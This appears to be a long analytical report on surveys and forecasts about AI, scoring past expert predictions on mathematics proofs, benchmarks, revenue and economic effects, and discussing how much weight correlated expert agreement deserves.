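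Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on more than its probability. MIT argues that most frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is plainly right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but those frameworks were not written for a catastrophe that could consist of lost privacy. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked American national security practitioners how much risk they would accept. In its *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Two respondents could be in that 61 percent with very different probability estimates if one tolerates much less risk than the other.

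### Can governments keep up?

Foreign policy experts come close to a consensus that the governance of AI will be fragmented. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey of 350 of them in July 2026. More than 80 percent expected fragmented governance in 2035, and only 5 percent thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up with the technology. More than 70 percent named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change, and 75 percent expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states.

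The same experts were divided on how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Forty-six percent thought only a few would, and 54 percent thought dozens of states and nonstate actors would. CFR suggests that the first group expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. Foreign policy experts know more about institutions than about computing, so their agreement on governance deserves more weight than their split on the technology.

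LEAP's panelists were a little less dismissive of governments. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this didn't count because the models had already been released. The two surveys are compatible, since governments can block a single release and still fall behind on everything else.

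### Should AI development slow down?

Researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 40 percent of researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent were in favor. Tech Brew (2025) reported that those who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to support fast development.

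Opinion may have shifted since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The 1,386 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had asked only for the means to control the pace of development. A bare majority is weak evidence of consensus even with a perfect sample, and on this subject the wording of a question can easily create or remove a majority.

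Hendrix (2026) collected five national polls of the American public from 2026 in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Pollster and month | What the question was about | Too fast, slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep going or speed up | 77% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% |
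| AP-NORC, September | Whether AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% |
| Fox News, January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or about right | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | What companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% |

Quinnipiac and CBS both polled American adults in the second half of September, but their results differ by 22 points, far more than sampling error can explain. Quinnipiac's question tied slowing down to checking that the systems are safe, which is hard to oppose, while CBS's gave no reason or end date. The share who wanted a complete stop was 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll and 12 percent in CBS's. Wording could affect researchers' answers in a similar way. Many who would reject an open-ended slowdown would probably support one that lasted until safety tests were complete.

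All five polls still found that a majority favored caution, so the public's unease doesn't depend on one wording. But views differ by party. In the CBS poll, 68 percent of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 41 percent of Republicans. Americans agree more on what the government should aim for. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought the government should prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control.

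### Which policies do experts and the public support?

Economists and the public differ on how to protect workers. Karger and colleagues found that 71.8 percent of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37.4 percent supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and 13.7 percent supported a government job guarantee. The public supported all three. The economists' preferences fit their forecasts, since retraining suits an economy that changes gradually. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, there might be few jobs to retrain for.

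Researchers in industry and at universities differ on rules for training data. According to Tech Brew, 25 percent of researchers in industry thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. University researchers sided with the public and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission from the data's creators.

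## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been?

Most of the effects experts expect AI to have on society are still too far in the future to check, but many forecasts for 2025 to 2027 can now be compared with events. Experts mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, and in mathematics the typical researcher's predicted date was decades too late. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue. So far, they have been right that the wider economy would change little.

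### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so roughly one in ten of the events rated at 10 percent should happen. The Brier score is calculated separately for each forecast, as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

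A forecast that scores 0.81 may still have been a good one. If events of a certain kind have a 10 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 10 percent can expect an average score of 0.09 over many of them, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. The first forecaster scores worse only in the one case in ten when the event happens. A single event therefore can't show that a forecaster is miscalibrated, and even ten events are barely enough. If each has a 10 percent chance, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them happens and a 26 percent chance that two or more do.

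One event can still favor one forecaster over another. If one gave it a 40 percent chance and the other gave it 10 percent, and it happens, the evidence favors the first by four to one.

Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30 percent every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 60 percent on 40 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and 10 percent on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better average score, 0.15, because the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

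Forecasts about AI are harder to grade than forecasts of rain because they tend to be right or wrong together. If research speeds up unexpectedly, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so ten misses in the same direction may come from a single mistake about the overall pace.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The clearest test so far comes from mathematics. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September of that year, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median estimate from 277 experts was 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 10 to 50 percent for 2030 and from 30 to 81 percent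 for 2040.

On November 20, 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and a computer had checked every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". If the proof itself is the criterion, the experts' median forecasts score 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040.

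The researchers in the December 2024 ESPAI survey were further off. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. AI did so less than two years after they answered. A median date is hard to score because it doesn't show how likely the researchers thought the event was by 2026. Even if they had given it a 10 percent chance by then, which seems generous for such a late median, their score would be 0.81.

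Users of the forecasting website Metaculus came closer. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median date was December 2033, though only 14 people had answered. That question used a harder version, in which the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 people gave a median probability of 40 percent that the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI, whenever that happened.

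### Does a proof count before the prize?

It is less clear whether LEAP's event has officially happened than whether a proof exists. Under the full rules, which Murphy and colleagues give, the answer is yes if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help is substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there are no credible reports, the answer is no. The rules don't require the institute to have awarded the prize.

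The Clay Mathematics Institute, however, considers a proposed solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, treated those conditions as part of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a verdict by the end of 2027 would have required a solution before the end of 2025. He therefore gave a 2 percent chance for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

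Many panelists with low forecasts used the same argument, and most with high forecasts didn't address the problems' slow history. The median of 10 percent thus mixes forecasts of when AI would find a proof with forecasts of when the institute would accept it.

The institute has not settled the matter. In its December 4 statement, it mentioned the announcement that a proof had been found and formally verified, but it also wrote that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and defended taking time over the evaluation. The Forecasting Research Institute could reasonably read this as a credible report of a solution or as a decision to wait, and the scores depend heavily on which reading it chooses.

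| Forecast | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Median expert, by 2030: 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Median expert, by 2040: 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mayland, by 2027: 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Mayland, by 2030: 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Mayland, by 2040: 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the answer is yes for all three dates, Mayland's scores total 1.36 and the median expert's total 1.61. Lower scores are better, so someone who answered 50 percent each time would beat both with 0.75. If the institute instead gives its verdict between 2028 and 2030, Mayland's total is 0.40 and the median expert's is 0.81, still slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time.

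The experts' forecasts are only partly defensible on the strict reading. A verdict by the end of 2030 requires a published solution by the end of 2028, and the announcement came two years before that deadline. But the institute made its only award so far, for Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after publication, so even a forecaster who was sure of a proof in 2026 could have doubted a verdict by 2030. The 2040 forecast leaves ample time for such a delay, yet the median expert still saw a 40 percent chance that AI would not have made a substantial contribution by then.

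### The evidence that panelists used

High forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Low forecasters mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

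Hassabis was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI announced a solution on September 8, 2026, about twenty months after his remark. A group of 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the equations "blow up", meaning they allow infinitely fast flow.

Mathematicians agree that this settles the official problem, but many consider a different version more important. Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official statement from 2000 allows an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's solution uses a very contrived force. Most specialists want to know whether the equations can blow up without one, and three mathematicians proved within days that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. On November 20, Alpöge and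 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper, written with AI help, that addresses the version without a force. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released the key numerical calculation. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet ruled on either result.

Several LEAP panelists had argued that the Millennium problems need deep new concepts. Skeptics could reasonably have defended this view after the September result alone, because the AI had succeeded partly by using an option that most specialists ignored. That defense fails for the Riemann hypothesis, which has no such option.

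AI had other successes besides these two. MICDE's *A proposed public registry*, from a computational research institute at the University of Michigan, mentions an AI-assisted breakthrough that OpenAI announced in May 2026 on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Another project resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who foresaw this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". A year of surprising theorems is better evidence that most experts misjudged how quickly AI would learn to do mathematics than a single one, which they could have missed through bad luck.

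### Benchmarks, revenue and use at work

Forecasts on other subjects were more accurate, though more were too low than too high. The next table combines LEAP's forecasts with those from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. In that survey, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the results.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
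|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
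| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work hours that AI assists, end of 2025 | LEAP | 4% | 5.7% |

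The problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, change over time, so its scores need careful interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, soon after the survey closed in December. The institute will count at least that score, which already matches the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. Todd gives 53 percent for the end of 2025 but doesn't say which problems he means.

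Both scores may be based on very few problems. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5, and that four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in all. Each problem in a set of 15 is worth almost seven percentage points. The experts still underestimated the result, but their median forecast of 14 percent meant about two problems, so they were off by about three.

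The figure for work hours is misleading in a different way. Panelists saw a starting value of 2 percent, so a forecast of 4 percent meant that they expected AI use at work to double. Murphy and colleagues explain that the researchers who produced the starting value later revised its midpoint for late 2024 to 4.1 percent. If the 5.7 percent is measured in the same way, AI use grew by about 40 percent, and forecasters overestimated its growth. Their forecast of the level was too low because the starting value they were given was too low.

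### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, gives two reasons for his errors, and both seem to apply more widely. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, and he often picked a number halfway between the two trends.

LEAP's forecast for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, suggests that other experts were at least as cautious. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. To reach the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double 1.18 times in 255 days, or once every seven months, which is METR's old long-run rate. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it would reach about 5.8 hours,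 assuming that it grows equally fast at 80 and 50 percent reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours for the end of the year was on track.

His other error was to treat benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. A model's score usually follows an S-shaped curve as its ability grows. On a test where every question is equally hard, equal steps in ability can produce scores of 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. Someone who sees the score rise from 2 to 12 percent and expects the same gain again will predict 22 percent, but the next score will be 50 percent.

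The same curve can make forecasts too high when scores are near the top, because equal gains in ability then add fewer points. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was already 71.7 percent when most of the AI Digest respondents answered, and some of them expected it to keep climbing steeply. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87 percent of the problems, so the median forecast of 88 percent required a single model to do slightly better than all of them combined. Epoch AI still finds the shortfall somewhat puzzling and says it may be due to chance.

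### Which forecasters came closest?

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a leader promised a result in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

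His ranking fits the Navier–Stokes case, but he based it on a few forecasts that he selected himself. The leaders' boldest predictions are also not due yet. Murphy and colleagues describe leaders of AI companies as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. If 2029 passes without it, the leaders' forecasting record will look much worse. Company leaders also know about unreleased models, so when they predict a result, they may have already seen most of it.

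Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that both they and the specialists in the 2022 persuasion tournament had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. These were MATH, which uses problems from mathematics competitions; MMLU, which covers exam questions from many subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. Across all the tournament's questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters had earned their records in politics and economics, which offered few precedents for AI's recent progress, and their general skill didn't prevent them from underestimating it.

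The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark results well, perhaps because most of them followed the field closely. Half expected human-level machines by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't necessarily support those beliefs. Epoch AI found that people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as people who expected them later. People can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about how relevant the tests are to replacing human workers.

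Their forecasts of risk were less accurate. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. Their median estimates were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, although three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' forecasting skill. Respondents had doubted in particular that models would give much useful help to people with little training in biology.

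### Forecasts that were too fast

Researchers in the field's early decades overestimated AI progress, so experts do not always underestimate it. In 1965, Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, which proved completely wrong. About two thirds of the computer scientists in Donald Michie's 1972 poll expected human-level machines within twenty or fifty years, but no machine had the general intelligence of an adult by 1992 or by 2022.

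Some recent forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked its first predictions. They compared the actual pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario, and estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%.

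The result depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging, which gave values between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they considered that a worse measure. They were grading their own work, though they chose the less flattering figure and published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result.

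The scenario, which many readers considered extreme, overestimated the pace of research but underestimated sales. It forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. However, its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, while the scenario had forecast $38 billion for the largest company.

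### The economy so far

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, and Todd, who was among them, concludes that they were right. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. Most data center spending goes to imports, which add to other countries' output. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", so almost all of the effect so far has come from building AI rather than using it.

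Even estimates of past effects can change a lot. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which Furman suggested that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of that year. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, half of one year's growth is 1 percent of GDP, well above his later figure for the whole boom. Whether an economic forecast seems right may depend on which estimate is current when someone checks it.

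The effect on jobs has also been small overall. Murphy and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that found little change in total employment, and a fourth that found significant declines in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. At the fifteen top technology companies in LEAP's fourth survey, people with up to one year of experience made up 7 percent of new hires, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. Some panelists attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy, and the hiring figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

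Forecasters deserve only modest credit for predicting that the economy would continue as before. GDP and employment usually change slowly, so someone who knew nothing about AI would have made the same forecast. The economists' prediction that growth will still be ordinary in 2050 is much bolder, and two years without unusual economic change barely test it.

### Do experts underrate capabilities more than social effects?

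So far, forecasts of what AI systems could do have mostly been too low, while forecasts of how people and institutions would respond have often been about right or too high. For example, respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but the actual share was about 0.6 percent.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and AI agents. But he also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological zones, neither of which happened as he described. He now thinks he was probably wrong that AI would shift people's political views. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories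 by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

Some of these social forecasts may have been early rather than wrong. Nardo describes politics as largely unaffected by AI until the middle of 2026, so a December 2025 survey of public concern could have missed a change that was about to begin. Capabilities are also easier to forecast, because benchmarks provide a regular series of past scores to extend. Epoch AI suggests that its forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data was scarcer.

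Revenue is the main exception, because it measures what people will pay for and forecasters missed it by more than they missed most benchmarks. An old starting figure of $4.7 billion might have misled the AI Digest respondents, as the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

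A company can buy an AI service within a day, and the payment counts as revenue at once. But the company has to reorganize its work to become more productive, and national employment changes only if many companies do so. This would explain why forecasts could be too low on sales and still right about GDP. The small effects on GDP and jobs measured so far therefore can't show whether experts are underestimating later effects.

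## How much weight should expert agreement carry in a forecast?

Experts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities but have judged its early economic effects about right. This mixed record is a reason not to simply adopt their median forecast when planning ten years ahead, though it would also be odd to ignore thousands of trained people. The weight their agreement deserves depends on how they reached it.

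### The case for deferring to experts

AI researchers know the methods, so they can tell a real advance from a staged demonstration better than outsiders can. Employees of AI companies also see results before the public does, which may be why recent forecasts by the companies' leaders were more accurate than most.

Averaging is another reason to trust a large group. If one respondent guesses too early and another too late, their errors partly cancel. When n people make independent errors of typical size σ, their average has a typical error of σ / √n, so if a hundred people were each off by about 15 years, their average would be off by about 1.5 years.

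Pooling forecasts also works in practice. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won the IARPA forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2013. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues estimate that better ways of combining forecasts improved accuracy by about 35 percent over plain averaging, while training forecasters and having them work together added only about 10 percent each.

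For ESPAI, however, the formula implies that if 2,778 respondents were each off by about 15 years, their average would be off by less than four months. That result is absurd, because the survey's two dates for human-level AI were 69 years apart.

### How many independent opinions is a survey worth?

The formula fails because AI researchers don't make independent errors. Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is personal. The correlation between any two people's errors, r, is then the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Averaging shrinks only the personal part:

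variance of the average = σ² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

A group of m people with fully independent errors would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of respondents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 2,778 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, m is about 10.

| Correlation of errors | 20 respondents | 339 respondents | 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 339 | 2,778 |
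| 0.01 | 17 | 77 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent respondents cannot exceed 1 / r, however many people answer. If the correlation r is 0.1, the first twenty respondents count as about seven independent ones, and the next 2,758 add only about three more.

If, for example, all the experts share an error of 5 years and each also has a personal error of about 15 years, the correlation between their errors is 25 / (25 + 225) = 0.1. Averaging 2,778 answers almost eliminates the personal errors but does not reduce the shared one. Statisticians usually calculate a survey's margin of error from the spread of the answers, which does not reflect the shared error, so the published margin would be a few months.

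Nobody knows the real correlation for forecasts of human-level AI. A shared error moves every answer by the same amount and doesn't change the spread, so it can be detected only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. A low correlation also doesn't guarantee an accurate average. If the personal errors in the example doubled to 30 years, the correlation would fall below 0.03, but the average would still be 5 years off.

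### Why AI researchers tend to be wrong together

AI researchers mostly read the same papers, follow the same benchmarks and use the same released models. After ChatGPT appeared, ESPAI's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier. If a chatbot's fluency is a poor guide to how soon machines will be able to do everything else, thousands of respondents made the same mistake.

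Experts may also share assumptions that brought them into the field. AI Impacts thinks optimism about AI makes people more likely to become experts in it, which would bias their forecasts toward earlier dates. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that the surveys the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on probably reflected a belief, common among AI enthusiasts at the time, in an approaching "singularity", when machines transform the world. Presenting that belief as survey data made it seem scientifically credible. This criticism is fair for Müller and Bostrom's survey, because many of its respondents came from conferences on general AI, but weaker for ESPAI, which invites people based on their publications.

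Researchers also pay attention to one another's forecasts. Someone with no firm view may start from a published median and adjust it a little, so the next survey's results partly reflect the last survey's. The wide spread of ESPAI's answers suggests that few respondents copy a consensus date, but if that date is wrong, even a slight influence on their answers creates a shared error.

In the IARPA tournament, Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters did better working together than alone, although discussion made them less independent. People who share good evidence should agree, and their agreement does no harm if the evidence points to the right answer. But the tournament forecasters soon learned which of their arguments had been right, whereas people forecasting a date decades away may share an error for their whole careers.

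### Does building AI make someone good at dating it?

Tetlock's earlier work is the best-known reason to doubt that expertise helps with long-range forecasts. In a study published in 2005, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple formulas that extended past trends. Experts who relied on one big theory were less accurate than more eclectic experts, especially on long-term forecasts in their own specialty.

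The study doesn't show that experts know nothing. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the participants were anonymous and were not competing, so it measured typical rather than best performance. A review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the experts forecast badly but others did worse. AI researchers also have regular series of test scores to work from, which political experts mostly lack.

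In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and that the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses can learn to sense that a baby is falling ill because they see many sick babies and soon find out which ones worsen. Stock traders also get plenty of practice, but they have few reliable cues for predicting which stocks will rise.

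Someone can have reliable intuition for one task but not for another in the same job. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An AI researcher who guesses whether a training run will work may learn the answer within days and can make hundreds of such guesses. But nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so no researcher has had practice predicting its date. Feeling confident doesn't make up for that lack of practice, because Kahneman and Klein found that people often feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

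The two conditions apply to intuition, so someone who builds an explicit model and tests its parts could do better. Few respondents could have done this in the roughly 16 minutes they spent on ESPAI.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI forecasting with tasks that experts do well. Experts tend to succeed when a task is repetitive, provides feedback, and can be broken into parts. In this comparison, predicting the date of human-level AI had only one clearly favorable feature, which is that people expect and tolerate errors.

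They then examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, and 39 percent of the 33 non-expert predictions, put it 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' and like predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert predictions rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had read a spreadsheet column as showing whether each person was an expert, when it actually recorded how the person had reached a prediction. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the results by type of predictor.

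| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ in how optimistic they were, but the table doesn't show whose predictions were right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also notes that people who thought AI was near were probably more likely to publish a prediction. The comparison with failed predictions is partly circular, because a 1960 forecast of AI within a century could not have failed by 2012.

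ESPAI's respondents expected AI to be about 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The popular claim that AI is always about twenty years away therefore has weak support, since only the 2023 estimate is close to twenty.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", which needs only work and money, from progress by "insight", which needs a new idea. People estimate grind fairly well. Armstrong and Sotala's example of something very hard to date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's AI in November 2026. Recent AI progress has included both kinds. Larger computers and more data improved models at a fairly regular rate until reasoning models arrived and changed that rate. Researchers could have forecast the regular improvement well, but they had no comparable way to date the arrival of reasoning models.

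### Incentives on both sides

Researchers who need funding have a reason to promise results soon. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that a date about twenty years away is especially convenient because it makes the work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the predictor's current career. Companies have a larger stake, since the prospect of human-level AI helps them raise money and hire people.

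Sarma and colleagues call it circular to treat the companies' huge investments as independent evidence that they believe their own forecasts, because the firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions. A firm that doesn't expect human-level AI soon might still invest heavily because it fears that a competitor will get there first.

Other incentives favor later dates. An academic who predicts a breakthrough too early looks foolish, but seldom faces consequences for wrongly saying it is decades away. Researchers also learned from the AI winters that overpromising can hurt the field. Concern about risk can push forecasts in either direction. A near date makes the danger seem urgent, which helps people raise money for safety research, while someone who thinks such warnings are a distraction may prefer a distant date.

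We can't tell from incentives alone which bias is larger. If funding and company interest dominated, researchers' forecasts should mostly have been too early, but their recent forecasts of AI capabilities have been too late. Caution could explain this, and so could slowness to absorb surprising evidence. In the IARPA tournament, Tetlock and colleagues found that underreacting to news was a bigger problem than overreacting. People can also easily find a motive for any forecast they dislike, so a forecaster's record, where one exists, is a better reason to adjust a forecast than a suspected motive.

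### How does this compare with the consensus on climate change?

Surveys of climate scientists and reviews of their papers have repeatedly found that well over 90 percent agree that human activity is warming the planet. People who want the public to take AI forecasts seriously sometimes cite this agreement, but it concerns something that has already happened and is supported by several kinds of evidence. Scientists measure temperatures on land and at sea, observe how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and identify the carbon from fossil fuels by its chemical signature. These methods are unlikely to share one error, since a fault in the thermometers would not affect the chemical analysis.

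A scientist who showed that the finding was wrong would become famous, and the data needed to try are public, so broad agreement probably would not have survived if the finding were false. A forecast of human-level AI in 2047 can't be tested this way until 2047, so researchers could agree about it for decades whether it was right or wrong.

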